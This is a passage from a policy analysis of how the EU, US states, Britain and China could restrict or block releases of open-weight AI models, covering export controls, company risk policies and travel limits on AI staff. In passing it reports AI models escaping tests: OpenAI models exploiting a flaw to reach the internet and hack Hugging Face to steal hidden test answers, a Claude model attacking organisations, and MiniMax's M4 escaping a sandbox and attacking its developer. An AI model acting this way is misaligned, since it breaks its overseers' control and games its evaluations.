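Suppose the Commission asks Moonshot to withdraw and recall K3. *Article 3* of the Act defines those terms only for AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model, and not for models themselves. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

By analogy, Moonshot could withdraw K3 by deleting the files from its Hugging Face page and ending hosted access in Europe. It could not recall K3 from other people's computers or take down copies that others had uploaded. Article 93 applies to providers, and the Commission regards the company that uploads its model as the provider, not the website that hosts the files. A hobbyist who reposts the weights may fall outside the Act, because a model is made available on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial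 activity.

A withdrawal would matter more to businesses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that national authorities enforce the rules for many of the AI systems that European companies build on other firms' models. Cloud firms and large customers would probably drop a model that the Commission had called unsafe. But the Act's definition of recall covers systems held by "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for private, non-professional purposes, and criminals would ignore the order.

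Older weights also get more time. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first cases are likely to concern closed models that escaped their tests in summer 2026. Two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, they were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own test. One of Anthropic's Claude models attacked three organisations.

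The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

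On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Both escapes happened during tests, and some lawyers think the Act does not cover them at all. Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The preamble, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this exclusion to companies testing future products.

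People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission's guidelines support this view. Under them, a model's life starts with its main training run, and the provider should assess systemic risks from then on. But the guidelines are not binding and can't override an exclusion in the Act.

The Commission has a better argument if Sol was already on the EU market when it escaped, because the test then did not come before its release. The Act also denies the exclusion to tests in real-world conditions, but it defines these as trials for gathering data outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began, so the Commission may do better to look for failings that continued after that date.

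Whether the exclusion covers everything before release matters even more for open models. If it does, an open developer has no duty to assess the risks until it uploads the weights, when it is too late to withhold them. If the duty begins with training, the Commission could find a breach and order an interim ban while the weights are still private. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that publication can end the exclusion even for academics.

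The Commission may also hesitate for practical reasons. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, Bertuzzi (2026) expects any decisive action on AI to anger Washington too.

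### American disclosure laws and proposals to block release

American states have so far required developers to disclose risks but have not given officials the power to stop a release. Several proposals in Congress would go further. The table compares these proposals with the EU's rules.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides on release | Standard for blocking | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
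| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developer, unless the Commission intervenes | Necessary and appropriate, or an apparent breach in an emergency | Lose their relief at systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developer | No power to block | Same duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Developer | No power to block | Same duties |
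| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Government must show the risk | No special rule reported |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill | 10^26 operations | Energy Department runs the tests | Developer has not taken part in testing | Same rule |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer could report that its model is good at breaking into hospital computer systems and still release the weights the same day. The state could fine the developer only if it had broken a rule, for example by releasing the model after promising in its own framework not to release such models.

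New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that a first violation will carry a fine of up to $1 million. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban, in 2024.

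That bill shows how hard it is to write one rule for both open-weight and closed models. It first required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which they cannot do once they have published the weights. After supporters of open models protested, legislators limited the requirement to copies that the developer controls. Developers of open-weight models could then comply, but the rule no longer covered the copies they had no way to shut down.

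In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not require model evaluators to be licensed, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

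A hearing before a judge would have given Anthropic the evidence it says it never received in June. A hearing would also guard against orders based on a grudge or a bad test. But "imminent" is a difficult standard for open weights, because the government might prove that a model can be used to attack hospitals without knowing who will use it or when. If a court waited for signs of a particular attack, the weights could already be public. A better standard for open models might be whether publication would make a catastrophe substantially more likely.

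Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid companies to deploy the most powerful models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Uploading weights would presumably count as deployment. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still publish the weights. Any law that let officials forbid publication would face the same First Amendment problems as an export order.

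### Britain

Britain has no law that requires developers to submit models for testing or lets the government block one as too dangerous. AISI depends on companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree international principles first, Business Quarter reported in December. In a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain will promote the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

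UK ministers might be able to use the Export Control Act 2002, which lets them restrict the transfer of technology abroad. Section 8 protects the freedom to make information generally available to the public, but lets the government interfere with that freedom when necessary, and only as far as necessary. A short-term order against publishing particular weights might meet that test if the government had strong evidence. Ministers would first have to put the weights on a control list. The order would not affect a model that a company in Beijing or California had published.

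## How China controls the release of weights

The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government is better placed than any other to stop such releases. Webster has no doubt that it could, "whether through legal or other means". The legal means are a registration system for AI services and a list of technologies that companies need permission to export, and the others are mostly private conversations between officials and companies. In October 2026 the government proposed adding the largest AI models to the export list, but it has not publicly stopped any major release.

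### Registering an AI service

China's main regulation on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and applies to companies that offer chatbots, image generators or similar services to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion, as any popular chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Webster describes the rules for services hosted in China as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring.

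The regulation does not apply to companies that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public. Suppose a startup in Hangzhou trains a model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face, but has no chatbot of its own. The startup probably has nothing to register under the wording of the regulation. If a travel agency in Chengdu then builds a public chatbot on those weights, the agency has to register it.

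Registration therefore gives officials no direct power over an upload, but it does give them leverage, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all run chatbots in China as well as publishing weights. If a developer released a model against the regulator's wishes, the regulator could act against its chatbot soon afterwards.

### The export catalogue

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which they have revised several times since 2001. Nobody may export the prohibited technologies. Exporters need a licence for the restricted ones and can freely export anything not listed. The catalogue already covered some AI before 2026. In 2020, the ministries added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses.

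The ordinary licence procedure has two stages. The exporter first asks for permission to negotiate, and the ministry has 30 working days to decide. The exporter may hold serious talks with the foreign customer only after getting this permission. After the two sides sign a contract, the exporter applies for the licence itself.

This procedure works for a company selling a manufacturing process to one foreign factory. It fits an open-weight release badly, because the developer has no contract to show the ministry and anyone with an internet connection can download the weights. If the ministries wanted to cover open models, they had to either change the procedure or make it a formality.

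### The summer talks and Xi's speech

Chinese officials often tell companies what they want before writing a rule, or instead of writing one. In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with large technology firms about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The state planning agency also attended. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three unnamed people, names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the participants. None of the companies or agencies responded to Reuters' questions.

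Two of the sources said the meetings covered limits on both closed and open models. One source said officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who can fund Chinese AI startups. Nothing was settled, and the limits might have applied only to future models. Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which they feared Washington might use against Chinese interests.

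At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts proposed going further on open models, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Under their plan, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file some information, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be available only inside China.

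On 17 July Xi Jinping, China's leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech calling on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many people took the speech as a promise to keep models open. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 ten days later.

Webster thinks this interpretation relies too heavily on one line. The first of Xi's four views on AI development was about openness, but in the second he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. He ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 Chinese AI plan, before modern language models existed. Webster concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

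After the speech, officials seemed unlikely to ban open release immediately, because their leader had just praised openness in front of foreign guests. But they could still decide that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

### Which models the October draft covers

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the export-control catalogue on 16 October (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

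The definition of a restricted large model is in an annex, from which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes. A model needs to meet only one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is "globally leading", which the annex defines as ranking in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

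Reports that the draft covers models in the world's top ten are correct but incomplete. The parameter test is the most likely to matter at first. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be a restricted model even if it ranked fiftieth. It probably would not meet the first test, which is 10^26 training operations. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, roughly ten times what it used for Kimi K2.

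The top-ten test is harder to apply. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the evaluations can concern performance, use or efficiency, and that the draft does not identify which rankings count, so a company could be eighth on one and twentieth on another. A model also has no public ranking until people outside the company have used it, so a developer that uploads the weights on launch day would have to guess where it would rank. A developer that first offers the model as a hosted service, as Moonshot did with K3 for eleven days, would have some results before it published the weights.

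A model can also drop out of the top ten because other companies release better ones. If American companies released five better models in a month, a Chinese model that had ranked seventh might no longer need a licence. The ministries seem to want this, since the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson says they will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

Other entries depend on a model's training data. Chinese law calls the most sensitive data, such as data vital to national security or the economy, "core data". "Important data" is a lower category. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on core data. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also restrict models of any size trained on important data. Developers are unlikely to train public chatbots on defence records, but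 a model built for a power company or a ministry could fall under these entries.

The draft has separate entries for agents. It would restrict exports of agent systems that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would go on the prohibited list, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

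The entries on hacking could affect open models most. Exporting AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws would require a licence, and exporting technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code would be banned. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry is worried about systems that write and modify such code on their own and could threaten critical infrastructure. The ministries probably had specialised tools in mind. But if a general model can write working attacks, as GLM-5.3 did against Firefox, officials could argue that its weights contain the banned technology and forbid their publication without passing a new law.

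The draft was open for comment until 15 November. It sets no date for the final version, which the ministries had not issued by 28 October, according to Token Runner. The model thresholds are therefore proposals, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October.

### Publishing weights as an export

Under the draft, publishing a restricted model's weights would count as an export. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson says that making AI technology open source is one of the kinds of technology export that would get an automatic licence or similar help, and that in most cases companies could export as soon as they had filed a report. The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there or do joint research using foreign resources.

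The draft also excludes technology already public through open release or academic papers. Like the exclusion for published material in American law, this covers weights only after they are uploaded, so a company still needs the automatic licence to release them for the first time.

The American rule on AI exports that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025 exempted published weights completely. China would require a licence for a new release but normally grant it at once. The difference matters mainly because the ministry would know about each covered release beforehand. If it disliked one, an official could telephone the company before the upload, and the company would have good reason to listen.

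This is much milder than what officials and legal experts had discussed in the summer. The spokesperson says the ministries consulted major companies before they published the draft, and the summer meetings may have been part of that process. Alibaba and Z.ai benefit from publishing their models, so they had an obvious reason to argue for an easy licence. Without a record of the meetings, outsiders cannot tell how much the meetings changed the draft.

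### Serving foreign users and sending them the model

The ministry says a company needs a licence to move restricted technology from China to another country. A model stays in China when foreign customers use it through a website in Shanghai, but leaves when a company installs it on a server in Frankfurt. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that the ministry treats each kind of business as follows.

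| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, app, website or online software | No export licence |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | No export licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs it on other servers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence |
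| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The US Commerce Department took the opposite position on access in June by treating a foreigner's use of Claude Fable 5 as an export. The Chinese approach is easier for companies to comply with, because they know where their servers are but often don't know their users' nationalities. It also protects a source of income. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that China appears to prefer to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access and operations abroad.

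A developer needs an ordinary licence to install a private copy of a restricted Chinese model abroad, for example on the servers of a bank in Singapore. But if the developer publishes the weights openly, it gets an automatic licence, and the bank can then install the model itself. The stricter ordinary procedure therefore mainly affects models that companies keep closed, such as some of Alibaba's and ByteDance's, and technical knowledge that they have never published.

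The exemption for users' own devices is also generous. When a small model runs on a phone in Jakarta, its weights are stored there, and a skilled user may be able to copy them. The ministry presumably thinks that a version small enough for a phone is much less sensitive than the original. Online access has a weakness too, since a foreign rival can use a model's answers to train its own, a practice called distillation. American companies have complained about this for years, and the draft would leave Chinese companies to deal with it themselves.

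EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules apply when they train or run a model on foreign-owned servers abroad. A laboratory that rents advanced chips in Malaysia, for instance, might have to send the weights there to use the chips. Getting an ordinary licence could delay that work by weeks, and some laboratories may have no good alternative because advanced chips are scarce in China.

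### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a Commerce Ministry website before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers sales of intellectual property abroad, licences that let foreigners use Chinese technology, and changes that put the technology under foreign control. It also applies to exports already under way on that date. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. On the form, companies name the exporter and recipient and state where the technology is going, what it is for and roughly how much the export is worth.

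On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration. Stan quotes the account as saying they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". MiniMax's statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day was more careful. The company said it had completed the formalities required for the open release and overseas licensing of certain models, some recently released and some still to come, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

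While the temporary rule lasts, the two companies can publish the registered models' weights and license those models to foreign customers. Both could already serve foreigners through an app or API without registering, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people around the world were already using DeepSeek. The announcements don't identify the registered models, so the registration can't be read as permission for everything the two companies might build.

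Registration is officially only a filing, and the ministry's announcement gives no grounds for refusing one, but the wording used by Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, makes it sound like approval. The account presented the two companies' success as good news, six days after a draft that had alarmed foreign users, which suggests that people had doubted the outcome. If the ministry can leave a registration unfinished indefinitely, it can stop a company that wants to obey the rules from publishing, though the first two cases took less than a week.

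### DeepSeek's three levels

The government's proposals would allow almost any open release, but some companies have begun to set their own stricter limits. On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. The company assesses the release of a model's weights separately from access through its website and API, so it may judge a model safe enough to offer online but not safe enough to release its weights.

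Before opening any model, DeepSeek tests it without the website's filters, because those don't come with the weights. 刘 explains that the policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. DeepSeek considers a model that can deceive people but rarely tries a different risk from one that deceives them often. It also considers the tools and resources a model would have.

For each risk, a model is at L1 if it is weaker than the best open-weight model, L2 if it matches or beats that model, and L3 if it matches or beats the best hosted models. An L1 model only has to pass the safety tests. At L2, the company must compare the model with its red lines, reduce the risks and get approval. At L3, it must document an assessment showing that the remaining risk is well below those lines.

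An AI science and technology ethics committee decides on the release of L2 and L3 weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. Some members will therefore decide on a product that their own teams built or want to launch.

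### One model's path through the levels

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, DeepSeek scores a new model out of 100 in each area. A higher score means the model has more of the ability that creates the risk.

| Risk | Best open model | New model | Best hosted model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 63 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 60 | 52 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 40 | 58 | L2 |
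| Loss of control | 35 | 30 | 50 | L1 |

DeepSeek assigns a level to each score separately, so the hacking score alone is enough to send the weights to the committee. The manipulation score would also be enough, because matching the best open model counts as L2. If DeepSeek used an average instead, the new model would look slightly weaker than the best open one, and its weights might be released without going to the committee.

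DeepSeek could first offer the model on its website with filters that block requests for attacks, if that version passed its own assessment. Meanwhile, the committee would look at how the model behaved without those filters. If it broke into a poorly defended test network in three attempts out of ten, the committee might send it back for more safety training, approve the release of the weights or keep them private.

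Now suppose further training raises the hacking score to 82, which makes the model L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek has to show that the model remains well short of a red line. If the line were breaking into a defended hospital network without human help, and the model managed this once in 200 attempts, the committee would have to decide whether that was far enough away, given that an attacker might be able to make 200 attempts.

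A model's level can also change because of what other developers release. If Moonshot published an open model that scored 70 for hacking, DeepSeek's original model, with its 63, would fall from L2 to L1 for cyberattacks. The committee would still have to approve the weights because of the manipulation score, but no longer because of the hacking score. The change makes sense in terms of marginal risk, because attackers would already have a better model. But one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone who follows such a policy.

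The comparison with hosted models is harder to defend. If Anthropic launched a hosted model that scored 90, DeepSeek's version, which scored 82, would drop from L3 to L2, and DeepSeek would no longer have to prove a safety margin. But if the filters on Anthropic's model worked, attackers would gain little from it, and DeepSeek's weights would be as useful to them as before. The best argument for the rule is that defenders may have used the hosted model to find and fix flaws. That takes time, though, and the level could change on launch day.

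The tests may also understate what people can do with the downloaded model. DeepSeek tests the model with its external filters switched off, but users can also remove the refusals trained into the weights. A realistic test would include a version fine-tuned to obey every request. DeepSeek's staff could easily make one, since they have the weights, the hardware and the skill.

### The abilities MiniMax held back

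MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, in early December. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that the company restricted some abilities in the public version and plans to provide them separately to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions".

MiniMax reported that, during training and testing, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks. It also found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs, then gained greater control of an outside machine and attacked MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

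If MiniMax has removed the dangerous abilities, releasing the public version is better than withholding the whole model. Most users want help with programming and office work, which the public version can still provide. But the research on retraining gives reason to doubt that the abilities will stay removed. M4's skill at finding flaws also depends on its skill at understanding code, which MiniMax has strong reasons to leave in the public version. Outside testers could check how easily the abilities return by fine-tuning the public M4 on hacking exercises and measuring how quickly it improves.

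M4 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, so it would be a restricted model under the October draft. The abilities that MiniMax held back resemble the hacking technologies on the same list. The company avoids exporting these abilities by giving them only to Chinese institutions.

### Whether the state asked for these policies

Neither the government nor the companies have published an order requiring DeepSeek's policy or MiniMax's decision. Ma quotes Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who calls the new rules "self-initiated". The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper that has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible, so the quotation is weak evidence that officials played no part.

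The timing gives some reason to suspect that the companies acted on official advice. The Commerce Ministry discussed limits on open models with companies in the summer and proposed export controls in October, and DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered with it within days. In December both announced their own limits, and Ma cites reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have disclosed new restrictions too. Officials may have given several competitors the same advice, but the companies could also have acted without any, hoping that voluntary limits would make a formal ban less likely.

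The committee in DeepSeek's policy does match a Chinese rule. Since December 2023, China has required organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee with at least seven members. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum and almost the same name. However, the rule does not require a committee to compare new models with the best open ones, so it explains DeepSeek's use of a committee better than it explains how the committee decides.

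The rest of the policy looks more European. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DeepSeek's list is almost identical. The code also asks companies to publish a summary of their safety framework, and DeepSeek's document is a summary on its website's transparency page. The European Commission had gained the power to fine such companies four months earlier, so if a government prompted this policy, it may have been the EU's.

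DeepSeek could equally have been following its American competitors, since a company that wants to be seen as their peer has reason to publish its own safety policy. 刘 mentions that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model until January, and that OpenAI said in November it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards.

MiniMax's decision is harder to explain by European law, which would not lead a company to reserve its model's hacking abilities for Chinese institutions. The decision more closely matches the October draft and the legal experts' proposal in May to keep the most sensitive models inside China. MiniMax may have read the draft and acted early. It would help to know who chooses the institutions that receive the stronger M4, and whether any of them work for the Chinese military or security services.

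## Exit bans and travel approval for AI staff

The October draft would let Chinese companies publish most of their models almost freely, but the people who build those models have become less free to travel. Bloomberg has reported that leading AI staff at private Chinese companies now need official permission to go abroad, as do some of their spouses and children. This requirement is known only from unnamed sources and applies even to people who have done nothing wrong. Separately, a published regulation in force since September lets ministries bar citizens from leaving if they break the country's technology export rules.

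### From advice to permission

For years, China has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and the heads of state-owned companies, which often keep their senior executives' passports. Private technology companies were mostly outside this system until DeepSeek became famous in early 2025.

In March 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials were telling AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was essential. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February, and another founder had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions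 from Beijing. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reported that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no official ban.

Soon afterwards The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees no longer had their passports. According to NDTV, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff to stop them going abroad without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was responsible, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees were affected. Whether the company or the government was responsible matters because an employer has no power to stop people at the border. China's Passport Law forbids anyone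 to hold another person's passport unlawfully, and an employee who got their passport back could in principle leave the country.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun telling startup founders, researchers and executives, at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before travelling abroad. Some private-sector engineers had already had to report their trips, but had not necessarily needed approval. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country, and not simply for their rank or employer. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carries the full story.

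Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and neither company nor the industry ministry answered its questions. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Other outlets repeated it, including Fortune, where *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) attributed it to Bloomberg, so the wide coverage is not additional evidence. Still, three newsrooms have now described steadily tighter limits over 15 months. Some kind of permission system very probably exists, but outsiders do not know how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse permission.

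### What the September regulation allows

Premier Li Qiang signed the published rules in July, and they took effect on 15 September. Much of the text covers other matters, such as safety warnings for tourists (Xinhua, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration*, 2026). Article 4, the part that concerns AI staff, gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table follows the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

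| What the person has done | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's provincial government once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
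| Broken export control, technology trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another central government department | None stated |

For the technology ground, a ministry must find both that the person broke a rule and that this may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, by the lawyers Song and Guan (2026), concludes that a person's job or employer is not enough on its own. The word "may" makes the second finding easier to reach. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times takes it to mean that officials will act before any harm is done.

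The ministry then tells the immigration authorities, who stop the person at the border. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, points out that this is the only ground with no time limit. An engineer may therefore have to wait until the ministry reverses its decision, whereas someone banned for fraud can calculate when the ban will end.

Article 6 requires the ministry to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and of the ways to challenge it. The regulation creates no special appeal, but under China's general administrative law people can usually ask a ministry to reconsider a decision or sue it in court. The ministry need not notify the person, however, if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since every ban on this ground is about security, the exception could cover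 a large share of them. Someone who never got a notice might learn of the ban only at the airport, and would find it hard to challenge undisclosed reasons.

Suppose an engineer from Hangzhou flies to Singapore and, without a licence, teaches a foreign company a training method on China's restricted list. Song and Guan warn that even a conversation could count as a transfer of technology, without any file crossing the border. When the engineer comes home, the Commerce Ministry could make both findings and block the next trip. Article 4 does not apply if the engineer has only accepted a job in California and has told the new employer nothing.

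The same article could strengthen the export rules on models. If the October draft becomes final, a developer that publishes the weights of a covered model without filing for its automatic licence will break a technology export rule, and the ministry could then consider an exit ban for the staff responsible. Rules on foreign investment that took effect in July work in a similar way. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says they restrict sending technical staff across borders. A startup that moved its engineers to Singapore, as Manus did before China blocked its sale to Meta, might therefore commit a violation that allows a ministry to consider an exit ban.

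### An older and wider power

Chinese officials could stop an AI researcher from leaving the country even before the new regulation. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets a central government department bar any citizen whose departure it thinks may endanger national security or interests, even if the person has broken no rule. China barred two of Manus's founders from leaving while it investigated the company's sale to Meta, months before the new regulation existed.

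The Express Tribune's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026) quotes Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official, as saying that the rules "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal basis. This is only partly right, because Article 12(5) of the older law already gave some basis for exit bans. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC (2026) interprets the new Article 4 as a clear basis for exit bans even when nobody has broken a specific export rule. Song and Guan's narrower interpretation fits the wording better, though a ministry that cannot prove a violation can still use the older law.

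The reported permission system fits neither provision well. Article 4 requires a violation, and Article 12(5) covers a decision that a particular person's departure is dangerous, not a standing duty to ask permission before every holiday. Officials may be relying on a broad reading of the older law, on unpublished instructions, or on the fact that few founders of Chinese AI companies would refuse a government request.

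### Spouses and children

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking now also need approval to travel abroad, even for a short trip (summarised by the Taiwanese journalist 黃, 2026, in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令*). The requirement is not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the family of everyone on the list. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), two of the sources said agencies had already told several people about the requirement, and officials planned to add more names to the list over time.

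Article 4 does not support this, because a schoolchild has not broken any export rule. Beijing has given no public explanation. The most likely purpose is to make sure that staff who get permission to travel come back, since few people will emigrate if their children have to stay behind. Officials may also fear that a foreign government could pressure an engineer through a relative abroad.

### Beijing's reply and its critics

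The National Immigration Administration responded to foreign criticism on the day the regulation took effect. It said the rules would not affect ordinary tourism, family visits, study or business, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). In the same article, an unnamed professor at China's police university says Article 4 does not target business trips or academic exchanges, because it requires both a violation and a danger. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports a similar assurance from the internet regulator.

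Critics doubt that the wording will restrain officials. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). He added in the same article that outsiders will understand how far the power extends only once officials have used it. By 6 November Hamamoto had found no detailed rules for applying Article 4 and no report of anyone barred under it.

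The immigration administration describes the text accurately and is probably right about most travellers. But its reply leaves out the permission system, which worries AI researchers most. An engineer on that list may need permission to attend an ordinary academic conference, even if they follow the export rules carefully.
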